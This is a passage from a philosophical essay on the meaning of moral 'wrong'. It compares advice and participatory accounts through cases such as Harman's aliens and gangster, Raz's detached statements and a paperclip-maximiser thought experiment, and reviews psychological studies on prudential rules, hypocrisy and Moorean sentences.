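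Michael Ridge has proposed a different hybrid, in which the property a speaker attributes to wrong acts depends on what that speaker disapproves of. A utilitarian who calls stealing wrong would be saying that it fails to maximise happiness, while someone else might be saying that it violates rights. People with very different moral views can therefore use the same word. But if a speaker's attitudes changed between line 1 and line 2, "wrong" could change its meaning mid-argument, which is the problem Geach raised.

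Reports of other people's beliefs raise a problem for the comparison with slurs. "The treasurer thinks that taking the money is wrong" helps explain why she leaves it alone, and the commitment that explains this is hers, not the reporter's. But when someone uses a slur to report another person's belief, we usually take the contempt to be the reporter's own. So if "wrong" worked just like a slur, people who reported the treasurer's moral beliefs would express their own commitments and leave hers out.

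Woods worries more generally that hybrid theories give belief so large a role that it is unclear what remains of expressivism's original appeal. A participatory theorist need not be very worried by this, since the account requires the friend to express a commitment but lets him express other things too. But the theorist has to be careful about what the belief is. An advice theorist could also propose a hybrid, on which "that would be wrong" states that the act would go badly for the agent and, by convention, expresses the speaker's commitment to a norm against it. The logic would work just as well, but once the auditors had left, the belief would be false and the friend would have to take back what he said.

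## Dissenters, outsiders and people who speak from a norm they do not accept

The treasurer and her friend are easy cases for the participatory account because they live under the same rule and both accept it. But people also call a practice wrong when everyone around them accepts it, or condemn strangers who have never heard of their rules. Some people use the word "wrong" without caring about any rule.

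### The reformer

A woman might say that slavery is wrong in a town where nearly everyone accepts it, including the magistrates, the clergy and many of the slaves. If she is expressing commitment to a norm that her community shares, she seems to have made a mistake, like a visitor to London who says that people there must drive on the right. Yet most people today would say that she was right, even knowing that nearly everyone in the town disagreed with her.

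One reply is that the town's norms already condemn slavery, though the townspeople haven't noticed. Gilbert Harman gave a good version of this reply in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975). He thought that morality arises from implicit agreement, which people have when each intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to follow them too, even if nobody remembers agreeing. He imagined a society in which everyone accepts hereditary slavery, but whose other principles, together with the facts, imply that nobody should own slaves. People there don't see the conflict because they believe a myth that slaves are less than human. Someone who exposes the myth can show the owners that by their own agreement they ought to free their slaves.

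Many reformers do argue like this. But Harman admitted that people don't always yield to demands for consistency, because they also dislike change and want to satisfy their basic desires. He used this to explain why most of us think cruelty to animals is bad but treat animals in ways we would never treat people. For the same reasons, a plantation owner could object only half-heartedly to the mistreatment of slaves.

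Harman also imagined a slave society with no such conflict, though he thought it unlikely. A slave revolt or a threat from abroad might give people there reason to change their agreement, but until they did, it would not be true under that agreement that the owners ought to free anyone. A reformer who told the owners they were doing wrong would have nothing to appeal to. She would have nothing to appeal to on Gilbert's theory either, because she and the owners have no joint commitment against slavery.

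The reformer might instead be speaking for a wider community. In 1787, the potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion showing a slave in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" A reformer who uses these words assumes that readers already owe something to men and brothers, and asks them to admit that the slave is one. This fits Sellars's view that to recognise someone as a person is to include them in the "we". But appealing to a wider community only helps if that community has a norm against enslaving its members, and for much of history it is doubtful that humanity had one.

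The
 suggestion that a reformer speaks for a future community is less promising. "People will one day reject slavery" is a prediction, and a slave trader could make it with regret. If slavery came back in the year 3000, nobody would conclude that the reformer had been wrong.

Gibbard avoids these difficulties because he doesn't require anyone else to accept the reformer's norm. She expresses her own acceptance of a norm against owning slaves and presses it on her neighbours. The people a norm covers need not be the people who accept it, and hers covers everyone who owns slaves, including Romans who died long before she was born. This answers the objection that her condemnation is only an invitation, and that someone who turns down an invitation to join a club isn't breaking its rules.

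It is harder for Gibbard to explain what entitles the reformer to make demands of people who reject her norm. Darwall's theory gives her and the slaves this standing without any prior agreement. I think the two theories combined give the best account of the reformer, if we drop the requirement that speaker and hearer already share the norm she invokes. They need to share only the ability to live by norms and answer for breaking them.

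Bostrom's *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022) describes "norm invasion", in which part of a group adopts a norm and gradually extends it by blaming people who break it. Reformers can appeal to norms that people already accept, but he thinks this is usually not enough, and that reformers must also convince people that supporting the change would serve them better than resisting it. Defenders of slavery can spread their norms in the same way, so a successful campaign doesn't show that the campaigner was right.

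### Aliens, gangsters and Hitler

Harman's relativism covers only what he called inner judgments. These are judgments that someone ought or ought not to do something, or that it was right or wrong of him to do it. Judgments that a man is evil or an institution is unjust are not inner judgments.

Harman imagined intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and don't care at all about human life or happiness. They have no reason to avoid an act just because it would hurt us. Harman thought it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would resist them, and call them terrible enemies that we should drive off or destroy. He took the same view of a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was brought up to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. This man's next job is to kill a bank manager called Bernard J. Ortcutt,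 and he would only laugh if we told him that he shouldn't.

According to Harman, an inner judgment implies that the agent has reasons to act, and that the speaker endorses them. He wrote this kind of "ought" as a relation between four things:

Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*).

In Harman's theory, the judgment that *A* ought to do *D* means roughly that, given *A*'s motivating attitudes *M* and considerations *C*, *D* is what *A* has the best reasons to do. The considerations matter on any theory. For example, given that you promised, you ought to go to the board meeting, but given that you are the only living relative, you ought to go to the funeral. *M* makes the theory relativist. Speakers rarely mention *M* because they assume they share it with the agent and the audience. Harman further hypothesized that *M* consists of intentions to keep an implicit agreement.

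The obvious objection to the participatory account is that the more callous someone becomes, the fewer things it is wrong of him to do, so the worst people escape judgment. The account was supposed to improve on the self-interest version of the advice account, which had the same problem with the callous treasurer.

Harman replied that these people escape only one kind of judgment, and a mild one. He thought it sounds too weak to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. We would rather say that Hitler was evil. We can also say that what Hitler did was wrong, or that it ought never to have happened, since neither is an inner judgment. Harman used the case of Stalin to argue that the enormity of the crime doesn't explain why "wrong of him" sounds weak. Suppose someone believes that Stalin foresaw millions of deaths, dreaded them and went ahead in anguish because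 he thought the alternative was worse. That person can say without oddity that Stalin ought not to have done it. The crimes are comparable in scale, so Harman concluded that the judgment sounds odd in Hitler's case because we assume that moral considerations couldn't have motivated him.

Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, accepts that remonstrating with the gangster is odd, but offers a simpler explanation, that it's pointless. If a friend runs someone over, telling him "You ought never to have done that" may be unfair, but it makes sense, whereas saying it to his station wagon does not. The gangster, unlike the car, would understand and probably agree if we told him that he ought to kill Ortcutt and get it over with, and if that sentence makes sense then so should its denial. Saying that he ought not to do it could also be useful to other people. Lomasky imagines a sincere Kantian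 who is horrified by murder but worries that the gangster did, after all, promise. "He ought not to kill Ortcutt" might settle the Kantian's mind, and it would be strange if the same judgment stopped making sense once the gangster was there to hear it.

I think Lomasky has the better argument. His explanation also covers Stalin, since one could at least imagine arguing with a man in anguish. But Lomasky hasn't shown that inner judgments about the gangster are true, only that they are meaningful and sometimes worth making.

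Whether they are true depends on which of these claims one gives up:

1. If it would be wrong of someone to do something, he has a reason not to do it.
2. The aliens have no reason not to harm us.
3. It would be wrong of the aliens to harm us.

Lines 1, 2 and 3 can't all be true. Harman rejects line 3. A Kantian rejects line 2, because reason alone gives any rational being a reason not to harm others, and Harman says he is assuming this is false. Darwall's view of blame also commits anyone who blames the aliens to rejecting line 2. Foot rejected line 1 when she compared morality with etiquette.

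Harman later used a version of the case to test whether his students were relativists. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, the visitors are Martians whom no human weapon can hurt and who have no reason whatsoever to spare us. Some students say at once that it wouldn't be wrong of the Martians to harm people. Others say it would be, but withdraw this when Harman reminds them that the Martians have no reason not to. A third group say they thought he meant only that the Martians had no self-interested reason, and they don't see how the Martians could lack a moral one. Harman counts only this last group as clearly not relativists. None of his imagined students says that it would be wrong of the Martians even though they have no reason to refrain. Foot's view allows that answer, and a student who gave it would not have to be a relativist.

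### The paperclip maximiser

In a more recent essay on much the same problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether moral authority makes sense to a subjectivist, meaning someone who thinks that what you should do ultimately depends on what you would care about if you were fully informed and had thought it through. His outsider is Clippy, an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would keep that goal even if it learned every non-moral fact, however long it reflected. You and Clippy find an empty planet. You want to fill it with flourishing, Clippy wants to fill it with paperclips, and you fight because neither of you will share or trade. Carlsmith says that, for the subjectivist, neither side is better from an impartial point of view, just as neither would be if Clippy were fighting a machine that wanted staples.

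Carlsmith then describes some bored men who beat up a homeless man for fun. Someone who comes across them and says "Stop" doesn't seem to be stating a preference or advising them on how to get what they really want. Carlsmith recalls a subjectivist who argued that the Nazis were wrong by their own values, because they really wanted security and were pursuing it in a very confused way. He doubts that our condemnation depends on this. Even if the Nazis were mistaken about their own values, pointing that out is different from telling them to stop. A man who refuses chemotherapy may also be making a terrible mistake by his own values, but that doesn't normally entitle anyone to order him into hospital.

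Adding objective values would not be enough either. Suppose pleasure really were objectively better than paperclips. One could then inform the men in the alley that they were failing to maximise pleasure, but that information wouldn't yet explain what entitles anyone to demand that they stop.

Carlsmith tentatively suggests that the authority comes from norms that a very wide range of agents have strong reason to commit to, because such norms let agents with quite different goals pursue them without destroying one another. On this view, to say "Stop" is to treat the men as members of a community of such agents. He thinks this respects them, because it doesn't treat them as mere forces of nature, like tigers or avalanches. Strawson drew a similar contrast between quarrelling with someone and managing him.

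This answers the outsider better than Harman does in one respect, because people can belong to the community without already having the right attitudes, so long as they have reason to acquire them. But powerful outsiders may have no such reason. The invulnerable Martians don't need our cooperation, and if Clippy could take the whole planet without a fight, it wouldn't need ours either. Carlsmith mentions that agents might choose the norms from behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know which of them will be strong. That would include the Martians, but it doesn't explain why Martians who know they are strong should care what they would have chosen if they hadn't known. Carlsmith also says that his suggestion doesn't really capture his reaction to the beating, which feels to him more like God roaring in anger.

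### The amoralist

Someone who makes moral judgments but doesn't care about them is a harder case for some versions of the account than the aliens, who make none. Suppose the treasurer says, "Yes, of course it's wrong," and transfers the £500 anyway. She feels no guilt then or later, doesn't mind when other people steal, and dismisses complaints about theft. She seems to have judged the theft wrong without accepting the norm against it, whereas a weak-willed thief might accept the norm and still break it.

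R. M. Hare's answer, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), was that people sometimes use moral words as if in inverted commas, to allude to other people's standards without making a judgment of their own. On this view, the treasurer means only that people round here call the theft "wrong". *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* connects Hare's view with G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences like "It's raining, but I don't believe it," which could be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. Hare held that a moral "ought" produces a similar absurdity when the speaker disowns the attitude that goes with it, so if there is no absurdity, the "ought" wasn't a moral one.

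David Brink replied in the 1980s that this doesn't take the amoralist seriously enough. She may think that other people are mistaken about many things, that theft really is wrong, and that this is no concern of hers, in which case she isn't just talking about what others call wrong. Hare can insist that she is using "wrong" in inverted commas without knowing it, but then his test can't be evidence about her case, because whether her sentence is absurd is what they disagree about. "I know it's wrong, but I don't care" doesn't sound nearly as absurd as Moore's sentence about the rain.

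Michael Smith compared the amoralist to someone blind from birth who wears a machine that lets him feel, through his skin, what colour things are. Such a person applies colour words as reliably as anyone else, but people can still reasonably dispute whether he has fully grasped what "red" means. Smith thought the amoralist's grasp of "wrong" is open to question in the same way, so Brink can't simply assume that she has made a real moral judgment. That is fair, but it doesn't entitle Smith to assume the opposite.

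A participatory theorist could concede the case to Brink without losing much. Copp, for instance, already allows for speakers who lack the commitment their words convey. The theorist should then claim only that moral judgments usually express commitment, and that they couldn't have the role they have if nobody were committed. If explorers found a town where everybody applied some word to theft, murder and lying, but nobody avoided those things, minded them or blamed anyone for them, the explorers would have little reason to translate the word as "wrong". The word might just describe some nonmoral feature those acts share, such as happening at night. It is much easier to understand a single amoralist living among people who care about such acts.

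If even one speaker can sincerely call something wrong without being committed to anything, commitment to a shared norm can't be all that the sentence means. Theorists who think moral judgments also express beliefs will find this easier to accept.

### The Catholic who knows rabbinical law

People can also have respectable reasons for speaking from a norm they don't accept. Joseph Raz described an Orthodox Jew who doesn't know his religious law well and asks a Catholic friend, who is an expert in rabbinical law, what he should do. Suppose he asks whether he may switch on a lamp on the Sabbath, and the friend says, "No, you shouldn't." Both know that the Catholic sees nothing wrong with switching it on. Raz called this kind of statement "detached".

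The Catholic's answer can be true, and it is useful to a man who couldn't have worked it out himself. It isn't prudential advice, since the Catholic doesn't claim that his friend will be better off without the lamp, and he would give the same answer even if the lamp would make the evening much more pleasant. It doesn't express commitment to the norm either, because the Catholic doesn't follow it in his own home. Nor is it quite Hare's inverted-commas use, at least where that means reporting what people generally think, because the Catholic could be right about a point of law on which half the congregation is mistaken.

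In Raz's other example, a meat-eater at a dinner party tells a vegetarian friend, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." A fellow vegetarian could use the same words and mean them as a full judgment. Harman (1978) had described a similar case in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, in which someone says, "As a Christian, you ought to turn the other cheek", and then announces that he intends to strike back. In Harman's formula, such a speaker picks out attitudes *M* that he doesn't share.

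Philosophers disagree about what a detached statement means. One might take the Catholic to be saying:

- If you intend to keep Orthodox law, then you ought to leave the lamp off.

McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, rejects this reading because it makes obligations too easy to create. The friend could bring it about that he ought to leave the lamp off simply by forming an intention. By the same pattern, someone who intended to be a serial killer would thereby come to be under an obligation to murder several people. McBride's alternative puts the "ought" in front of the whole conditional:

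- You ought to see to it that, if you intend to keep Orthodox law, you leave the lamp off.

The friend can now comply either by leaving the lamp off or by giving up the intention. The would-be serial killer can comply by giving up his plans, and he ought to comply this way because there is also a norm against murder. McBride explains this "ought" by the demands of rational consistency. But whether the statement is true also depends on what rabbinical law says, which may be difficult to interpret.

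McBride's reading deals well with the serial killer, but it makes agreement between committed and detached speakers hard to explain. He holds that "You ought to leave the lamp off" expresses a different proposition when a committed speaker says it than when a detached speaker does. Suppose a rabbi overhears the Catholic and says, "He's quite right, you shouldn't." The rabbi seems to be agreeing with what the Catholic said, not just with a claim about consistency. Raz wanted "ought" to keep one meaning throughout, which makes the agreement easy to explain. But then the meaning of the words alone can't make a statement of what a norm requires an expression of commitment. *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* sides with Hare against Raz here, or at least against Raz's examples, and argues that Raz's idea of detached normative statements runs into trouble.

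A participatory theorist can say that hearers assume commitment unless they have reason not to. Both friends know that the adviser is a Catholic, so nobody takes him to be committed to the Sabbath rule. If a stranger told the man that he shouldn't switch on a lamp on the Sabbath, the man would naturally assume that the stranger was also Jewish and strictly observant.

The Catholic also depends on people who accept the law. He learned it from the writings of rabbis who thought it bound them, and his answer is useful to his friend only because the friend thinks the law binds him too. A historian can make detached statements about a code that nobody has followed for a thousand years, but people once lived by it and criticised one another under it. If everybody had only ever spoken about rabbinical law as the Catholic does, describing what it required of somebody else, it would have been a set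 of instructions rather than a norm.

### Which community counts

The Catholic and his friend both know whose law they are discussing. Someone who just says "That's wrong" usually doesn't specify a community, and most people belong to several.

In Bostrom's outline, a society's moral norms are the rules that its members' praise and blame would follow if their attitudes were slightly idealised, for instance by correcting plain errors of fact. These are not exactly the rules that members would recite, or the ones they actually enforce. Bostrom keeps the idealisation slight because an accused person can often point out an error to her accusers, but can't make them reflect for a million years. If only that much reflection would change their minds, they will still punish her.

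This allows Bostrom several possible verdicts on the reformer, whom he discusses as a religious dissenter in a community with a different faith. She may be mistaken. She may be right and her community mistaken, if a little correction would lead its members to agree with her, as in Harman's society with the myth about slaves. Or a little correction might split the community into two roughly equal factions, and then there may be no fact about who is right.

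Suppose instead that one community holds that everybody ought to favour blue people exclusively, and another says the same of green people. Bostrom suggests that if they live far apart, the blues can treat the greens' "ought" as a different word, of interest mainly to anthropologists. If they meet often, this becomes inconvenient, and it is better to say that they really disagree. A view is then correct if it would prevail under slightly idealised conditions, and if neither would, both are wrong. Bostrom recommends that the two communities work out some shared norms, which will probably take compromise.

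Power has an uncomfortable role in views of this kind. Bostrom says that powerful people have more influence on which norms a group adopts, and Harman took unequal power as evidence for his theory. Most people think harming someone is worse than failing to help him. Harman explained this as the result of a bargain, in which rich and poor both gain from a rule against harm but the rich would lose from a strong rule of mutual aid. Lomasky reports Christopher New's objection that strong poor people would gain little from a rule against harming weak rich ones, so not everyone would agree even to that rule. If so, the bargain doesn't explain why people think harm is worse. Even if the objection fails, people with nothing to bargain with have reason to worry about what the others will agree on. Bostrom answers that norms protecting the weak can arise anyway, perhaps because one part of an elite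 needs popular support against another, or because some influential people are kind.

He also gives a more ambitious answer, that a dissenter might still be right by the standard of what he calls higher morality, even if her own community would never come to agree with her. Communities sit inside larger ones, as a family sits inside a profession or a town, and those sit inside humanity as a whole. At the top he imagines a "cosmic host", which might consist of superintelligences, galactic civilisations or a god, and whose norms make up this higher morality.

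It is hard to say why the largest community should have final authority. Bostrom compares a dissenter to a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior one. The worker has to obey the junior manager, but he should also keep track of what the senior manager wants, since it affects how the junior one will treat him. Bostrom adds that someone may care about the higher norms for their own sake. But if the worker doesn't, he has learned only whom it would be imprudent to displease, which is prudential advice.

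## What experiments show about moral and prudential judgment

Philosophers who argue about cases like the treasurer's mostly rely on their own reactions. Psychologists have put similar cases to other people, including three-year-olds. The psychologists seldom had the advice account or the participatory account in mind, so it takes some care to tell which findings bear on either.

### Hitting a friend, touching a hot plate, hammering with a sponge

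According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators began in the 1970s to ask young children about misbehaviour such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school. The children typically thought that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said. Later researchers found the same pattern in people of many nationalities and religions, though there are exceptions. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) found that many adults thought it acceptable for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago, but not today.

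This test doesn't separate morality from prudence, because touching a hot plate is also a bad idea whatever the teacher says. In "Children's Conceptions of Moral and Prudential Rules" (1984), Marie Tisak and Turiel argued that acts that hurt the person doing them are a separate category. Dahl and Schmidt summarise this line of research in "Preschoolers, but not adults, treat instrumental norms as categorical imperatives" (2017). They report that preschoolers object to such acts, usually because of the consequences for the person doing them, and that preschoolers think these objections depend less on a rule than objections to breaking a dress code do.

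Dahl and Schmidt asked whether people think a rule still applies to someone who lacks the aim it serves, which is closer to Kant's and Foot's concerns. They interviewed 69 children aged three to five at preschools in the western United States, and 30 undergraduates at a university there. Everyone heard six short stories. In one, John hits a nail with a sponge, and either wants to get the nail into the wood or doesn't. In another, someone touches a hot plate, and either wants to be happy or doesn't. In a third, someone shoves another person, and either wants that person to be happy or doesn't. The interviewer then asked whether the act was okay.

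Adults in pilot interviews had found the children's stories comical, so the undergraduates heard more realistic ones about watching television instead of training for a race, cycling without a helmet and hitting someone in the face. A second group of 30 undergraduates heard the children's stories. The table gives the percentage of undergraduates who said the act was okay.

| Type of rule | Group | Agent has the aim | Agent lacks the aim |
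|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | First | 30% | 97% |
| Instrumental | Second | 33% | 77% |
| Prudential | First | 17% | 59% |
| Prudential | Second | 39% | 37% |
| Moral | First | 0% | 3% |
| Moral | Second | 0% | 0% |

Hardly any of the undergraduates accepted not caring how the victim felt as an excuse for hitting someone. This counts against the weaker version of the advice account. If "not okay" had meant "this won't get you what you want", they should have excused the hitter as readily as the man with the sponge. The result would not have surprised Foot, who never denied that people apply the moral "should" to others regardless of what they want.

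The results bear less on the self-interest version. The undergraduates mentioned consequences for the agent when explaining 53% of their objections to prudential lapses and only 2% of their objections to moral ones. But the moral stories described only the victim's suffering, so the undergraduates had little else to mention. Dahl and Schmidt didn't vary whether the hitter stood to gain. To test this version directly, researchers could tell people that the treasurer's risk of discovery was 50% or 1%, and ask whether taking the money was wrong.

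One row of the table fits poorly with Kant's view. Most of the second group thought it was not okay to touch a hot plate or fall down the stairs, even for someone with no wish to be happy. Dahl and Schmidt suggest that these injuries seemed to result more directly from the act than a cyclist's head injury does, and they leave open when people treat prudential rules as conditional. Perhaps the undergraduates thought that a burnt hand is bad for you whether or not you mind. In that case, moral rules aren't the only ones that apply to people regardless of their aims, and an advice theorist who distinguishes interests from aims can explain some of morality's unconditional tone.

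Undergraduates in the second group still distinguished the two kinds of rule when asked to choose between "silly" and "mean". Of these, 85% called the prudential lapses silly, and only 7% called the moral ones silly. That choice of words also helps explain the odd result in the table that about two thirds of undergraduates said it was not okay to use a sponge to drive in a nail. Dahl and Schmidt suspect that these participants would have said "silly" or "irrational" if they could have chosen their own words.

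The children treated all three kinds of rule as binding whatever the agent wanted. They accepted 31% of the instrumental lapses, 9% of the prudential ones and 4% of the moral ones. The character's aims made no significant difference, although the children could usually say what those aims were. So many preschoolers think that John shouldn't hit a nail with a sponge even if he doesn't want to drive the nail in.

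The children's reasons for objecting differed by the kind of case. In 77% of the prudential cases they objected to, they mentioned what happened to the character. In the moral cases, they mentioned the effect on other people (44%) or said something like "that's not nice" (29%). In the sponge case, they tended to point out that the nail wouldn't go in. These children could tell a moral reason from a prudential one before they showed any sign of Kant's distinction between hypothetical and categorical requirements.

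One explanation is that young children take rules to describe how "we" do things, and so overlook what a particular person is trying to achieve. Dahl and Schmidt think this is possible, but they also mention more ordinary explanations. The children may have found it hard to imagine anyone doing something so unusual, or may have been saying what they would prefer. The samples were small and came from one part of one country. There seems to be much less evidence from elsewhere on how people distinguish moral from prudential rules than on how they distinguish morality from convention.

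### What people expect of someone who condemns

If the treasurer's friend says that taking the money would be wrong, people will probably assume that the friend wouldn't take it himself. Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand tested this assumption in five studies, reported in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017).

In the first study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 online participants read about an athlete who took drugs, a student who cheated in a chemistry exam, an employee who let down his team and a hiker who was unfaithful. In each story, either the character whom participants would later rate or someone else condemned the misdeed. Participants thought better of that character for condemning the misdeed, but only if they had no information about how the character behaved. In the second study,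 condemning a misdeed improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that".

In the third study, which had 451 participants, Becky and a friend talk about an acquaintance who downloads music illegally. Depending on the version, Becky says that this is morally wrong (the hypocrite), says that she doesn't do it (the liar), or says nothing. She then downloads music illegally herself. Participants read four stories of this kind and rated the characters on traits such as honesty and likeability. The average ratings were 32 for hypocrites, 36 for liars and 45 for those who had kept quiet. A replication attempt with 338 people gave averages of 35, 36 and 47. The difference between hypocrites and liars was no longer significant, but the sample was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. It is fairly safe to conclude that people think worse of hypocrites and liars than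 of silent offenders, but the evidence that they think worst of hypocrites is weaker.

Jordan and her colleagues argue that people judge hypocrites harshly because hypocrites deceive others about their own conduct. The fourth study supports this. Participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act but admit that they sometimes do it, no more harshly than people who do the same thing and never criticise anyone. In the fifth study, hypocrites who admitted to a different but equally serious misdeed were not judged more favourably.

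If the participatory account is right, people should also be lenient towards an honest hypocrite. By confessing, he treats the criticism as fair when it applies to him, which is part of accepting a norm. But the leniency doesn't show that he expressed acceptance of a norm when he condemned the act. Participants were reacting to what they had learned about his behaviour, and a person can break a norm he accepts or follow one he doesn't accept, like the treasurer who fears the auditors.

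Prudential advice can also mislead people about the adviser's conduct. If a man tells his friends to buy shares in a company while he is secretly selling his own, they will resent him when they find out. So the experiments would favour the participatory account only if people inferred more about the speaker's conduct from "that would be wrong" than from "that would be foolish". Jordan and her colleagues compared condemnation with denial and silence, and it would be useful to add a comparison with prudential advice.

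Even a large difference wouldn't settle what "wrong" means. The researchers wrote in *The Real Problem With Hypocrisy* (The New York Times) that people object to the misleading implication of a hypocrite's moralising. But what people infer from a remark need not be part of its meaning. "The auditors are coming on Friday" can serve as a warning, but the warning isn't part of what the sentence means. The treasurer may infer that her friend is honest only because she has noticed that people who condemn theft don't usually steal. This inference isn't very secure, because people's conduct commonly falls short of the standards by which they judge others, as *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025) points out.

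Anderson et al. (2024) note in *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required* that condemnation also seems to inform people about the norms behind it. A newcomer who overhears the friend may learn something about how the members treat one another's money. This is closer to what the participatory account needs than information about the friend's own honesty. But the newcomer could learn it just as well from a detached statement by someone who despises the members and their rules.

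*On being honest about dishonesty* (2023) reports six studies, with 3,545 participants, that compared people who say "It is never okay to lie" and then lie with people who say "It is sometimes okay to lie" and act accordingly. The second group was penalised more, even though few participants took the absolute view themselves. Participants thought that someone who rejects all lying is more likely to be honest in future. This suggests that people judge a moral statement partly by how firmly it commits the speaker, and that they can penalise a speaker more for openly stating a looser standard than for failing to live up to a strict one.

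### "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it"

Expressivists need moral words to be connected to the speaker's attitudes, regardless of how the speaker then acts. If "murder is wrong" expresses disapproval just as "it's raining" expresses belief, then "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" should sound as odd as G. E. Moore's "It's raining but I don't believe it." Jack Woods argued in 2014 that it doesn't, and that this is a problem for expressivism. Copp, however, thought it semantically inappropriate to call an act wrong without disapproving of it.

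Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, asked English speakers whom they recruited online. In each study, participants read 16 sentences and said whether each one made sense. The main comparison was between sentences like these:

- Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong.
- Murder is wrong but Ann doesn't think that it is wrong.
- Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it.
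- Murder is wrong but Bill doesn't disapprove of it.

The sentences about Ann and Bill were controls, because other people can disagree with the speaker. Other versions replaced murder with volunteering, eating meat or "what she did", in case participants rejected a sentence only because they thought that anyone who tolerates murder must be insane. A preliminary study with 49 participants after exclusions found that "I don't think that it is wrong" produced about the same contrast with its control as "Murder is common but I don't think that it is common".

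Study 1 had 48 participants after exclusions. They accepted the "I" sentences significantly less often than the sentences about Ann and Bill, but the gap was smaller for "disapprove" than for "think". They accepted "I don't disapprove of it" at a rate no different from chance, so they were roughly as divided as the philosophers.

Soria-Ruiz and Franzén then tried to rule out two alternative readings of "wrong". Some participants might have taken it to mean "usually wrong", so in Study 2, with 53 participants, they added "under any circumstance". This didn't detectably change the gap between "I" and "Bill" for disapproval. Others might have taken "wrong" in Hare's inverted-commas sense, as a report of what people generally think, so in Study 3, with 54 participants, they used sentences such as "Murder is wrong, that's my opinion, but I don't disapprove of it". The gap for disapproval was wider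 than in Study 1, and participants accepted the "I" version less often than chance. In all three studies, the gap for disapproval was smaller than the gap for "think".

Woods objects to the inverted-commas explanation because people can also use "delicious" to report someone else's taste, yet "Broccoli is delicious but I don't like it" sounds bad. For example, a man might call a cat food delicious because his cat can't get enough of it. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén tentatively reply that it is easier to attribute a moral view than a taste to a whole society. People can naturally report local opinion by saying "Around here, eating pork is wrong," but not by saying "Around here, pork is delicious."

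The design also has two problems. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén excluded people who showed too little sensitivity to Moore's paradox, 32 of the 80 recruited for Study 1 and 47 of the 100 for Study 2. They planned this as an attention check, but it ensured that everyone who remained saw a marked difference between the "think" sentences, while nobody had to pass a similar test on "disapprove". That may explain part of the difference between the two verbs. In Study 3, the words "that's my opinion" may do more than rule out inverted commas. They also express a personal stand, and part of the clash with "I don't disapprove" may come from that stand rather than from the word "wrong".

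With those reservations, the experiments support a real but imperfect connection between calling an act wrong and disapproving of it. The disapproval doesn't seem to be part of what the sentence states. "Jakob had coffee and no one had coffee" is a contradiction, and it remains one when placed after "if". But "If murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it, then I've missed something" makes sense. The same is true of belief, since a person can sensibly say "If it's raining and I don't believe it, I'm going to get wet."

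Some participatory theorists also have something slightly different from disapproval in mind. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén say that "Murder is wrong, but I nevertheless plan to do it" seems fine to them, and they count this against theories on which moral statements express plans, as in Gibbard's later work. They didn't test the sentence, and Gibbard could reply that people sometimes plan to do what they forbid themselves. A better test of the participatory account would be a sentence in which the speaker calls murder wrong but says he wouldn't hold himself or anyone else to a rule against it, but they didn't test that either. For the advice account, the obvious sentence to test is "Taking the money would be wrong, but it wouldn't do you any harm," which doesn't seem odd.

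### Why people make moral demands at all

Evolutionary theorists have tried to explain why moral judgments differ from statements of preference. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, illustrated the difference in a 2018 article. Someone who loves chocolate ice cream doesn't mind if others can't stand it, but someone who loathes Nazis wants everybody else to loathe them too, and would rather not socialise with anyone who doesn't. Stanford used the term "moral externalisation" for people's tendency to experience moral demands as coming from outside them and applying to everyone alike.

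He thought this needed explaining, because natural selection could have made people kind the way it made them fond of sugar, by giving them a strong desire. His explanation is that kind people are easy to exploit. If people who feel bound by a norm automatically demand that others follow it too, and are reluctant to deal with those who don't, then kind people will tend to cooperate with one another rather than with exploiters.

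In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), Michael Tomasello begins with pairs of early humans who could get enough food only by foraging together. In his account, partners came to think of themselves as a "we" with a joint commitment, much as Gilbert describes two people on a walk, and each accepted that the other could protest if he didn't do his part. Later, cultural groups regulated themselves in the same way, and the partners' expectations of each other became norms for all members.

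Tomasello's evidence comes largely from children. In experiments that Gräfenhain and colleagues published in 2009, an adult either agreed with a child to play a game together or simply joined in, and then stopped playing. Three-year-olds tried to bring the adult back more often if there had been an agreement, but two-year-olds made no such distinction. When the experimenters lured three- and four-year-olds away from a game, those who had agreed to play were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for instance by handing over a toy. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) found that children conform more readily to something presented as a norm than as a preference, even when another child presents it, so they aren't only deferring to adults. These results show that young children are sensitive to agreements and norms, but not how our ancestors became sensitive to them.

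Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber proposed a more self-interested origin for morality in "A Mutualistic Approach to Morality" (2013). They imagine people choosing whom to work with. A hunter who keeps too much of the catch loses his partners to someone more generous, while one who gives away too much gets less than he could have. If everyone has equally good alternatives, an equal split serves each of them best. Over many generations, this competition favours people who care about fairness. The argument is close to Gauthier's, but it relies on natural selection instead of rational bargaining.

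Baumard, André and Sperber argue that the most reliable way to seem fair is to be fair. Someone who is fair only when it benefits them will sometimes misjudge the risk of discovery, and others will be watching for signs of this. They conclude that natural selection produced people who value fairness for its own sake. On this theory, people condemn the treasurer because she has been unfair, even if they evolved to react this way because it benefited their ancestors.

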